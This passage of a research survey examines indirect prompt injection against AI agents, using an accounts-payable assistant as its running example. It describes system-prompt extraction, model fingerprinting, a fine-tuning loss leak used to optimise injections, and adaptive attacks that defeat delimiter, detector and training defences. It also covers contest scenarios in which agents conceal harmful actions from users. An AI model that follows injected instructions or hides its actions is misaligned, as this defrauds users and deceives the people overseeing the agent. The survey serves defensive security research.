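| Tool names | Not measured separately; one attack gained about as much without them | Five open-weight models |
| Product, exact tool schemas, system prompt, private data | No separate measurement found | None |

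## Can the attacker discover the hidden prompt, model and tools?

By definition, the grey-box attacker can't see the prompts or the weights. But anyone can buy a commercial product and study it, and some vendors publish the details this attacker is supposed to lack. The accounts outsider could spend weeks studying the clerk's assistant before sending an email.

### The vendor's prompt

An agent's vendor writes system prompt instructions that go to every customer, and a customer may add private ones, such as a payment limit.

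The vendor's part of the prompt is often easy to get. *Arbiter* (2026), a study of conflicts within system prompts, collected the prompts of three coding agents from public files. OpenAI keeps the Codex CLI prompt as a text file in an open repository. Google's Gemini CLI builds its prompt from pieces of open code, so the researchers wrote a program to assemble them. They found Claude Code's prompt in the package users download to install it.

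An attacker who has the code may still not know the exact prompt that a particular user's agent receives, because Gemini CLI adds or omits sections depending on its settings. The researchers switched on every optional section, which gave them the longest version.

Vendors also disclose things by accident. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Claude Code Leak Reveals Secrets*, Anthropic mistakenly included a debugging file in a public release of Claude Code in March 2026, which exposed the program's source code. Within hours, people had copied the code to other sites.

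Other prompts come from people who persuade a chatbot to reveal them. *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (in.gr, 2026), a Greek news article that cites the Washington Post, describes a collection of these prompts by Asgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland. The prompts run from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot.

Published copies of hidden prompts can be wrong or out of date. When a supposed GPT-5 prompt appeared on Reddit and GitHub, Digital Trends' *‘You are ChatGPT’* reported that nobody had proved it authentic and that it might be a decoy. OpenAI had not confirmed it. The company also described GPT-5 as a system that routes requests, which makes a single fixed prompt less likely.

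### How reliably can people extract prompts?

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to question 41 commercial models and reported in *Just Ask* that it extracted the system prompt from all of them. For most of the models, they had no true prompt to check the answers against. They counted an extraction as successful if repeating and rewording the questions produced similar answers (an average similarity of at least 0.7). A model that always gave the same stock description of itself would pass this test.

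Most of the answers were vague. Only one, from Grok, contained actual prompt text. Zheng and colleagues classed 29% as detailed reconstructions and 68% as little more than the model's identity and general principles such as honesty. They queried the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, and a model reached this way may have little or no hidden prompt to reveal.

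Their checks against known prompts are more convincing. The text extracted from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that its developer, xAI, had published. For Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, whose prompts are in their source code, the scores were 0.87 and 0.67. The researchers obtained nearly 7,000 tokens of Claude Code's instructions simply by asking for them.

In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) extracted prompts from their own copies of six coding agents. They point out that the vendor's prompt is the same in every installation, so an attacker who extracts it from a private copy also has the victim's. They tried ten extraction methods on 25 combinations of agent and model, and at least one method recovered part of the prompt in 20 of them. Four of the five combinations for which every method failed used GPT-5.

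A plain request recovered text from only three combinations. The most effective method relied on a tool that the researchers had added to their own copy of the agent. Because most of these vendors keep their prompts private, Xie and colleagues measured completeness against the combined text that all the methods recovered. This comparison cannot detect text that every method missed.

Similarity scores can also make a failed extraction look partly successful. In a separate test on simulated agents, most of the weaker methods scored between 0.46 and 0.69, although they often returned only paraphrased fragments or refusals. Codex CLI's 0.67 may therefore mean that little of its prompt was extracted, though the two studies calculated similarity with different models.

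### The customer's instructions and tools

A customer's private instructions are harder for an outsider to reach. The closest evidence comes from custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people build by adding their own instructions, files and tools. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) tried to extract the builders' instructions from the most popular custom GPTs and succeeded over 80% of the time. Its attacks on the builders' own tools and files always succeeded. It also cites an earlier survey of the top 10,000 custom GPTs, which found nearly 90% of the system prompts exposed.

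But anyone can open a popular custom GPT and question it, whereas the outsider in the accounts example cannot question the clerk's assistant. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* similarly assumes that an attacker may infer the prompt by probing, because the target is a public chatbot that accepts unlimited questions. A malicious insider with an account on the company's assistant could also probe it this way.

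Telling a model to keep its prompt secret gives limited protection against someone who can question it. Zheng and colleagues tested four frontier models with prompts they had written. An instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the average similarity between the extracted and true text from 0.72 to 0.68, and a long description of known extraction techniques reduced it to 0.59. Wu and colleagues had more success with protective wording on custom GPTs they had rebuilt, so the choice of words may matter. But the clerk's company probably gets most of its protection from controlling who can use the assistant.

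The same division applies to tools. The prompts Xie and colleagues extracted included the descriptions and arguments of the agents' built-in tools, which are the same for every customer. The tools a customer adds are private. *ContextLeak* (2026) points out that a list of these added tools can reveal a person's work or employer. Its attack uses a malicious tool to extract that list, the user's request and the conversation history, but the victim has to install the tool first. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who reconstructs the documents behind a tool by asking the agent questions, so the attacker needs access as a user.

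The outsider has neither kind of access. They could use an injection to try to get the assistant to email them its instructions, but they would have to make that injection work without knowing the instructions.

### The model's identity

Vendors often say which models their products use, but they may list several. Xie and colleagues tested one release of the coding agent Cursor with six different models. A product's name can also suggest the wrong model. Chen and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Code on MiniMax-M2.1, a model from another company.

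An attacker can't reliably identify a model by asking it. Of the 41 models that Zheng and colleagues questioned, 11 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports the same problem and presents a way to recognise a model from its answers to other questions.

A useful question for this purpose has two properties. Different models answer it differently, and the same model answers it consistently whatever its system prompt or settings. For a question q, the researchers want a large value of

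E[ d( LLM_v(q), LLM_v′(q) ) ]

and a small value of

E[ d( s(LLM_v(q)), s′(LLM_v(q)) ) ]

- v and v′ are two versions of a model, or two different models.
- s and s′ are two configurations of an application, including its system prompt.
- d is a measure of the difference between two answers.
- E is the average over pairs of versions in the first expression and pairs of configurations in the second.

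A classifier then identifies the model from its answers to all the questions. Using eight questions, it distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. Pasquini and colleagues tested it only on simulated applications they ran themselves.

A later test on a different task gave much weaker results. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to identify the parent model of each of 22 suspect models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for five and in the top three for 11. Tracing a model's parent is probably harder than recognising an unmodified model, but an attacker would face a similar problem if the company had trained its model further.

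The outsider could question their own copy of the assistant instead of the clerk's, but what they learned would apply to the clerk's copy only if both used the same model.

### Weights and training loss

An attacker who can identify an application's model has white-box access to it if its weights are public. Pasquini and colleagues identified an application's model, then used gradients from a local copy to optimise an injection for it. If the company deploying the model had trained it further, the public weights would only approximate the ones in use.

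The vendor of a closed model keeps the weights private, but its other services may leak information that helps an attacker. Some vendors sell fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a customer's examples. The service reports the training loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the desired output for each example.

Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, used this number to attack Google's Gemini models. They submitted possible injections as training examples, with the attacker's goal as the desired output, and made the training so weak that the model barely changed. The reported loss then indicated roughly how close each injection was to working. Their experiments suggested that

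reported loss ≈ K(X) + l × (average loss per output token)

Here X is the input, l is the length of the output in tokens, and K(X) is an unknown amount that depends on the input. K(X) therefore adds noise when the attacker compares two injections. Even so, when the researchers compared ten small variations of a question, the one with the lowest reported loss was usually among the best few by its true score.

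They then optimised the tokens around 40 ready-made injections. As a control, they ran the same procedure with random numbers in place of the reported losses.

| Injection | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Optimised with random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Optimised with the reported loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The leaked loss therefore added about 21 percentage points on each model, and trying many variations accounted for the rest of the gain. All the attacks together cost less than $10, though optimising each injection took about 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

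This attacker also had information that the accounts outsider lacks, because Labunets and colleagues included the complete system prompt and user request when they optimised each injection. They measured what the models wrote, such as a misleading summary, and did not test whether an agent would make a harmful tool call.

Google restricted the service in April 2025, about five months after Labunets and colleagues reported the problem. It limited how weak the training could be and required batches of at least four examples, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single input. The researchers thought that some other vendors' settings might allow a similar attack. The leak, now closed, shows that a vendor can keep a model's weights secret and still give an attacker more information than the model's written answers.

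### Rehearsal on a bought copy

An attacker with a copy of the product can test injections without alerting the victim. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who uses the agent as an ordinary customer would and sees only whether each attack succeeds. Its program starts with a collection of injection templates, has a language model rewrite the promising ones, and keeps the versions that work on more tasks.

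Chen and colleagues give their attacker more feedback. Their program, IterInject, reads the agent's tool calls and determines whether the agent ignored the injection, detected it or carried out part of it. A language model then uses this diagnosis and the earlier attempts to revise the injection. The table compares both programs with fixed injections from the benchmarks.

| Program | Target | Fixed injections | After rehearsal |
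|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVigil | o3-mini, AgentDojo | 38% | 71% |
| AgentVigil | GPT-4o, web tasks | 36% | 70% |
| IterInject | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AgentDojo | 32.9% | 47.8% |
| IterInject | Qwen3.5-27B, AgentDojo | 26.3% | 32.4% |
| IterInject | MiniMax-M2.7, AgentDojo | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| IterInject | GLM-5.1, AgentDojo | 11.6% | 17.5% |

The two programs' success rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and selections of cases. Much of AgentVigil's improvement came from better starting templates, which succeeded 63% of the time on AgentDojo and 54% on the web tasks before the program revised them. Rehearsal added another 8 and 16 percentage points, respectively.

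AgentVigil provides some evidence that an outsider's rehearsed injections still work on tasks the outsider has not seen. Against o3-mini, at least one of its five best injections succeeded in 65% of the AgentDojo cases held back from the search, compared with 34% for the fixed injections.

Rehearsing on the wrong model can be worse than not rehearsing. Wang and colleagues tried the injections developed on o3-mini against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and these injections succeeded 3% to 4% of the time, compared with 8% to 12% for the fixed injections. Against GPT-4o, the rehearsed injections did no better than the fixed ones. These are all older models, but the results suggest that an attacker should identify the victim's model before relying on rehearsal.

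IterInject provides weaker evidence about what an attacker could gain by practising on a bought copy. Chen and colleagues refined each injection on the same case they used to measure success, so their attacker was in effect practising on the victim. The study does not show how much of the improvement would remain when the attacker moved from a private copy to somebody else's agent.

Their test on Claude Code has the same limitation. The researchers tried 39 templates on each goal, with up to ten rounds of revision per template, and counted the goal as achieved if any attempt worked. An outsider could not send the clerk hundreds of emails without attracting attention. IterInject achieved five of nine goals, compared with one for an unrefined injection. It fully achieved all three goals that involved leaking information but none of the three that required lasting changes to files.

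The agent in this test ran on MiniMax-M2.1, and the researchers set it to approve every tool call automatically. The result therefore does not show how Claude Code would behave with a Claude model or with a person checking its actions.

Chen and colleagues also departed from their own attacker model, in which the attacker has no access to the system prompt. They based 12 of the 39 templates on Claude Code's prompt and message formats, which they obtained by intercepting its network traffic. Those templates succeeded on 16.7% of the combinations of template and goal, compared with 11.5% for the general templates. This is weak evidence that knowing the prompt helps, since the two groups also differed in other ways.

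An attacker may not always be able to buy a copy of the agent. Xie and colleagues could not test newer releases of GitHub's Copilot because GitHub had suspended new individual subscriptions in April 2026. An attacker who already had a subscription would not have had this problem.

### What a private copy cannot reproduce

A bought copy of the agent does not include the victim's data. The outsider can fill it with invented invoices and supplier records, but cannot know which genuine emails a search might return instead of theirs, or whether the supplier's real bank details would contradict the false ones.

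The attacker's copy also lacks the company's settings. The company may have chosen a different model, connected its own bookkeeping software or required a second person to approve new bank details. According to in.gr, individual users can also add their own standing instructions. An injection that works on a copy with automatic approval might fail if the clerk's assistant requires confirmation.

The attacker also doesn't know the victim's history, even if they know how the product is designed. IBTimes UK reports that the leaked Claude Code files revealed how the program organises its memory, with a short index that points to information stored elsewhere. The files would not show an attacker what any particular user's agent had remembered.

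Finally, the copy may become outdated. Zheng and colleagues describe their extracted prompts as a snapshot from January 2026 and say vendors could revise the prompts at any time. The outsider would have to keep checking for changes until the clerk's assistant read the email.

### Secrets and undisclosed details

A detail is secret if learning it requires access that the vendor or the company withholds. If the attacker can learn it from public files or by studying a bought copy, it is merely undisclosed. For a product on general sale, much of what a grey-box attacker lacks by definition is merely undisclosed, but most details specific to the particular customer are secret.

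| Hidden item | Status for the accounts outsider | Cost to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's system prompt | Public or undisclosed | Free if the agent's code is open; otherwise a copy of the product and some testing, with no guarantee of the exact text |
| Built-in tools and their schemas | Public or undisclosed | About the same as the vendor's prompt |
| Model | Usually undisclosed, unless the company chose its own | Reading the documentation, or a few questions to a copy that uses the same model |
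| Weights of an open model | Public | A download, once the attacker knows the model |
| Weights of a closed model | Secret | Unknown; the approximate training loss was available for under $10 until Google restricted it |
| Company's own instructions and added tools | Secret | An account on the company's assistant, or a malicious tool that the company installs |
| Clerk's request, data and history | Secret | A stolen account, a malicious tool or an earlier successful attack |

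## Which defences depend on the attacker's ignorance?

Some defences fail once the attacker learns a secret. Others contain no secret but fail once the attacker designs an injection to get past them. A few are meant to hold even against an attacker who knows exactly how they work. The outsider in the accounts case can buy a copy of the assistant and study it for weeks, but cannot see what the clerk's copy generates while it runs, so it matters what must stay hidden for each defence to work.

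### Secret tags and delimiters

The simplest secret is a fixed string in the system prompt. A developer might enclose all outside text between two unusual strings, called delimiters, and tell the model to obey nothing between them. If the vendor wrote the delimiters, an outsider can extract them from their own copy and write the closing delimiter partway through an email, so that the rest of the email looks like part of the clerk's request.

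A fresh random tag for each request removes this risk. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) generates five tags per request with HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a code nobody can predict without the key. One tag encloses the user's instruction and another encloses the outside text. The other three mark the model's reasoning, its response to the user and its response to anything else. The model may answer every instruction it finds, provided it puts each answer in the correct tag. An ordinary program then keeps only the response to the user.

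An outsider who knows this scheme still doesn't know the tags. Those in the paper's example have eight hexadecimal characters, so a blind guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. But the model may also break the rules without seeing a correct tag. If g is the chance of a correct guess, which we can assume always works, and r is the chance that the model breaks the rules anyway, then

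P(success) = g + (1 − g) × r

Since g is practically zero, the attack succeeds with probability r. Making the tags longer does nothing to reduce r.

Wang and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the defence but not the tags. The injection contained invented tags and asked the model to put its answer to the injected task in the section reserved for the user. The attacker didn't need to know that section's tag, because the model could copy it from its own prompt. In the main test, the attack never worked on GPT-3.5 but succeeded 26% to 34% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It failed on both models in InjecAgent's tool-use cases.

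The rules about where to put each answer seem to have mattered more than the secrecy. Adaptive attacks succeeded 6% to 18% of the time without the tags, and 34% to 56% of the time with the tags but without the rules. The paper attributes this test to GPT-3.5, but its figures for no defence match those for Llama 3, so the exact success rates are doubtful.

*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) tested direct injection against fresh delimiters and against delimiters drawn from a public pool of 84 pairs. On Llama 3.3 70B, one disguised attack succeeded 88% of the time against the pool and 38% against fresh delimiters. No delimiter leaked in either test and the attack text was fixed, so fresh delimiters can't have helped by stopping the attacker from using a stolen one. Perhaps they were easier for the model to recognise. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the difference was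 small enough to be due to chance.

The model always repeated its delimiters when an attack asked it to, whether they were fresh or reused. But a leaked fresh delimiter is useless for the next request, and the accounts outsider would not normally see the assistant's answer.

If the clerk's assistant used FATH, the outsider could not forge the end of the email but could still write that the supplier has changed banks. The model might then put the outsider's account number in the authorised response, because the clerk did ask for a payment to that supplier. The tag identifies which request the model is answering but does not verify the facts the model uses.

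### Hidden tests

MELON uses a hidden test. It runs the agent once with the user's request and again with a dummy request, such as summarising what the tools returned. If both runs produce the same tool call, the text the tools returned probably caused it, so MELON flags an injection.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON with and without knowledge of how it works. Without that knowledge, their automated search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. With full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, the search found injections that had no harmful effect when the agent was only summarising, and success rose to 95%. The attacker's ignorance therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. But even the ignorant attacker could try many injections and learn from the results, which the accounts outsider could do only on a bought copy with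 the same defence.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test measures a defence against injections written beforehand, while an adaptive test lets the attacker revise injections with the defence switched on. MELON was one of 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested adaptively. Most had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Some of the 12 were defences against jailbreaking, which the researchers tested separately.

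In every attack, a program proposed injections, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best injections to produce the next batch. The following table compares static and adaptive results for defences against indirect injection, including some from other studies. The tests differ between rows, so only the change within each row is informative. Even within the Gemini 2.5 row, the two figures come from different test sets.

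| Defence | How it works | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text and tells the model not to obey it | About 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | About 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
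| Gemini 2.5's training | Trains the model on automatically generated attacks | 18% | Up to 94.6% | Shi and colleagues |
| AttriGuard | Checks whether a tool call survives when outside text loses its influence | 0% | 6.6% | He and colleagues |

Sandwiching failed because it only reminds the model of the user's task. Successful injections often presented the attacker's task as a required step in the user's task, so the reminder gave the model no reason to refuse.

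Detectors, which are separate models that look for injections, did little better. Adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which would help a great deal. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag much of the clerk's genuine mail.

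Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave their attackers large computing budgets and feedback from the target. These rates therefore do not estimate the accounts outsider's chance of success. But the researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people. The participants had limited information and feedback, yet collectively they succeeded on every case in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

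Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reported a similar result a few months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They broke eight defences, with success rates that Shaw gives as above 50%.

AttriGuard held up much better. Before each tool call, it removes anything resembling an instruction from the outside text, runs the agent again, and blocks the call if the agent no longer makes it. He and colleagues found that, against the same all-knowing adaptive attacker, the other defences that had done well in static tests let through 29.5% to 82.0% of attacks. These are the designers' own tests, though, and they acknowledge that AttriGuard has no proof of security.

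### Google's tests on Gemini

Shi and colleagues on the Gemini team compared the two kinds of test more systematically. They tuned injections on an undefended Gemini 2.0 and tried them against eight defences, then tuned new ones with each defence switched on. They did this with three attack methods, and the new, adaptive injections did at least as well as the originals in 16 of the 24 comparisons.

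In the other eight, the old injections did better. The team suspects that some defences make the attacker's search harder to guide without making the model much safer. A tester who ran only adaptive attacks would overrate such a defence, so it makes sense to report the higher of the two figures.

One of the most effective defences was a warning, placed after the retrieved text, that told the model not to reveal the user's private information. The team's tree-search attack, adapted to the warning, succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0. On Gemini 2.5, it succeeded 94.6% of the time without the warning and 6.2% with it. Position seems to matter, since an explanation of injection attacks placed before the retrieved text helped only slightly, even against static injections.

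But this warning only guards against the theft of private information. It could also stop the assistant from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it suits tests in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call. It would not help the clerk, because the outsider wants to change a payment and doesn't need to learn anything private. The company could write a different warning against accepting new bank details by email, but suppliers sometimes change banks.

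Training had a similar limit. Google's training data included attacks that misuse the email tool but none that misuse the calendar tool. The success rate of tree-search attacks on the email tool fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5, while the rate for the calendar tool fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

Models have improved since then. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But a model that resists attacks in one setting can still be vulnerable in another. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

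Any of these defences may therefore stop an outsider who sends the clerk one standard injection. The outsider would have a better chance after identifying the defence, buying a copy of the product and practising on it, but the defence's static score is a poor guide to how much the chance would improve.

### Fewer tools

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a move since 2024 towards enforcing security outside the model. Ordinary software applies fixed rules to what the agent may do, instead of relying on the model to refuse. An attacker who knows the rules still can't change them.

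The simplest rule is to withhold tools. Shaw tested a program that works out from the user's request which tools the task needs and hides the others. One of 43 attacks on GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with the program, but a single success is too few to measure the benefit. A different defence, which had a second model judge each tool call, stopped no additional attacks and raised the rate of wrongly blocked tasks to 11.5%.

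If the payment tool is hidden when the clerk asks only for a summary of the morning's mail, no email can make the assistant draft a payment, however much the outsider knows. Hiding tools does not help when the clerk asks for the week's payments, because the assistant then needs the payment tool.

### Separating the plan from outside data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, prevents outside text from choosing the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

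1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the outside text and extracts values such as an amount or a date. It cannot call tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and with who may read it.
4. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against a security policy.

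If the clerk asks for the week's payments, the planner might write a program that finds unpaid invoices, takes the amount from each, looks up the supplier's account number and drafts the payment. An instruction in the outsider's email to make an extra payment has no effect, because only the quarantined model reads it.

The email might still supply a false value, which is where the policy comes in. When the interpreter calculates a value c from a and b, it keeps the history of both:

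sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

The company could then allow a draft payment only if

sources(account number) ⊆ {clerk's request, supplier records}

An account number from an email would fail this check, even if the quarantined model had copied it into a summary first. But the policy would also block a payment to a genuine new supplier whose details appear only on an invoice.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much CaMeL's policies reduce task completion on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, it also completed 37.5% with the policies on, so a better planner may not help when the policy forbids what the task requires. No attack succeeded with the policies on, though some test runs did not finish.

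Very few attacks succeeded with the policies off either. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that would not normally appear in a plan for the user's task, so the separation alone should stop those attacks. The policies could still be worth having, because AgentDojo's attacks are mostly planted commands, and an outsider who knew about CaMeL would plant a false account number instead.

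### Costs on small models

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compared several such defences on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's own model writes the rules or plan that software then enforces. CapLite, the researchers' own design, derives its rules from the tool schemas. It fixes the list of actions before the agent reads any outside text, and allows an action only if the user's request states every recipient, account and amount involved.

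| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

The two safest defences completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. CaMeL failed some tasks because the model wrote programs that would not run. Larger models in the Gemma 4 family wrote more reliable programs, but across all 15 models this problem showed no significant trend with capability. He and colleagues found that, on larger models, CaMeL reduced usefulness by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens.

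Xu and colleagues' results also show that enforcing rules in software is not enough if a model writes the rules badly. Progent's rules let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. An attacker who knows the design can benefit from a mistake in the rules even without being able to change how they are enforced.

### Attacks that remain

CapLite's guarantee covers only actions and their targets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that injected text can still influence dates, the wording of a message and the agent's final answer. For example, injected text could make the clerk's assistant report that a supplier is owed nothing.

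A user can also let an outside document control the agent. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. With CaMeL's policies off, the planner wrote a program that chose from a set of tools based on the file's contents, so an attacker who controlled the file could direct the agent. Garby and colleagues recorded two successful attacks of this kind.

In another task, closer to the accounts case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose planner may approve the use of particular outside data before the agent reads it. On GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of ordinary tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on the bill task.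 Without the planner's approval, the software blocked the attack, but it would have blocked the genuine bill too, because software that tracks where data came from cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a false one in the same file.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a similar problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. It added checks to catch misleading screen content, but a fake cookie banner still got through because the checks could not reliably tell it from a real one.

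Connections between agents can also break the separation. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave an orchestrating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent their own copies of CaMeL, with no security policies. The orchestrator inserted text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so an injection in the database made the messaging agent email private data to an outsider. Passing outside data through a separate channel reduced attack success on their benchmark to zero, compared with 0.2% for individual CaMeL agents and 12.9% without CaMeL. It also made the agents less useful, though the loss was smaller for stronger models.

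The tracking can have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a secret condition causes the program to change it, but not when the condition causes the program to leave it unchanged. The unchanged value still reveals whether the condition was true. An attacker who studies the code is more likely to find such a gap, so a defence designed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge must also be implemented without gaps that attacker could exploit.

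### Human approval

When the rules cannot determine whether an action is safe, the agent can ask the user. CapLite does this when a recipient or account number appears only in outside data. If the clerk says "prepare the payments due this week", the request contains no account numbers, so the clerk would have to confirm each one. Xu and colleagues counted every such question as a failed task, and these questions accounted for 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks.

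Approval depends on what the clerk knows, not on the outsider's ignorance of the defence. A message asking whether to pay the usual supplier gives the clerk little reason to refuse, especially if the assistant has been misled about who sent the new details. The coding agents that Choi and colleagues tested were misled about senders in this way. A search found no study of how often people approve harmful agent actions out of habit.

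A better message would show that the account number differs from last month's and came from an email. The clerk could then call the supplier on a phone number already in the company's records, which the outsider's email cannot change.

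## How closely do tests and real attacks match this attacker?

Most published success rates come from attackers who could read the victim's conversation, try hundreds of times, or both. The accounts outsider can do neither, which suggests the published rates are too high for this attacker, but some features of the tests lower the rates.

### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published in March 2026, reports on a contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a screen.

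Each scenario began partway through a conversation, after the user had made a request and the agent had called some tools. The participant filled a gap in the latest piece of outside text. In one scenario, the user had asked about urgent emails, and the gap was in the body of a marketing email. The injection had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In nearly every scenario, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened.

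By this measure, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The participants found at least one working attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios included in the final results, and on Claude in 13 of them.

The participants knew much more than the outsider does. They could read the whole conversation up to the injection, including the user's request and the tool results. They knew the exact tool call they had to cause, but not the full tool definitions. They also saw each response immediately and could revise the injection before submitting it for judging. They knew less than the outsider in one respect, because the organisers hid the models' names.

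The paper therefore calls its rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. The participants' access supports that description, but the 0.5% and 8.5% rates are averages over people of very different skill and include every abandoned draft, so a good injection could exceed them. The concealment rule lowers the rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those.

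The quality of the injection matters a lot. In a rerun, 2,679 previously successful attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, about five times each model's competition rate. Some of the attacks had originally succeeded on the same model, which raises these figures. Still, an outsider who starts with a proven injection could do better than the average participant, who could see the full conversation.

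That view may not have mattered much anyway. Gray Swan's analysis found 63 nearly identical injections that had worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. All of them came from one participant, who presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls. This fits the earlier evidence that an injection's form can matter more than the facts in it. But the participant still knew which action each scenario required and could see whether each injection had worked.

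### Goals close to the user's own

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker, a language model that writes the injections, even more information about the task. The model receives the user's request, the text surrounding the injection and an example of a correct result. For agent tasks, it also gets the tool descriptions and some details of the starting situation. But it gets no feedback on how the target responds, because the researchers fix the injections in advance and use the same ones on every target model.

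The purpose of all this information is to choose a better goal. Many tests use a goal that has nothing to do with the user's task, such as printing a particular word. Gong and colleagues suspected that a model might reject such an obvious diversion and still accept a small change to the right answer. They define the set of nearby goals as

T_near = N_ε(y_ref) ∩ D

- y_ref is a correct result for the user's task.
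- N_ε(y_ref) is the set of results that differ from y_ref by no more than ε, on some measure of difference.
- D is the set of results that are incorrect or harmful.

In their example, a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. An otherwise correct announcement that gives the time as 11 a.m. belongs to T_near. A payment with the right supplier, amount and date but the outsider's account number would also belong to T_near.

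The researchers compared these nearby goals with fixed ones on seven models, allowing three attempts per case. The nearby goals succeeded more often on every model, in language tasks such as answering questions and in agent tasks. In the language tasks, their success rate was higher than that of the fixed goals by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points when the goal was an incorrect result, and by 1.7 to 17.3 points when it was a harmful one. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, the fixed goals succeeded in 3.2% of cases and the incorrect results in 36.7%.

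The study's rates are probably too high for the accounts outsider, because the study's attacker reads the request and the outsider can't. But whenever the clerk asks for payments, the outsider's goal is already close to the request, so a test built on unrelated goals could give a rate that is too low. The study's main comparison doesn't show which effect is larger, because it doesn't separate the benefit to the attacker of having a goal close to the request from the benefit of the information used to choose that goal.

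### Developers' figures

AI developers now publish injection results for their own products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, covers several kinds of attacker. Anthropic announced that model's successor on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

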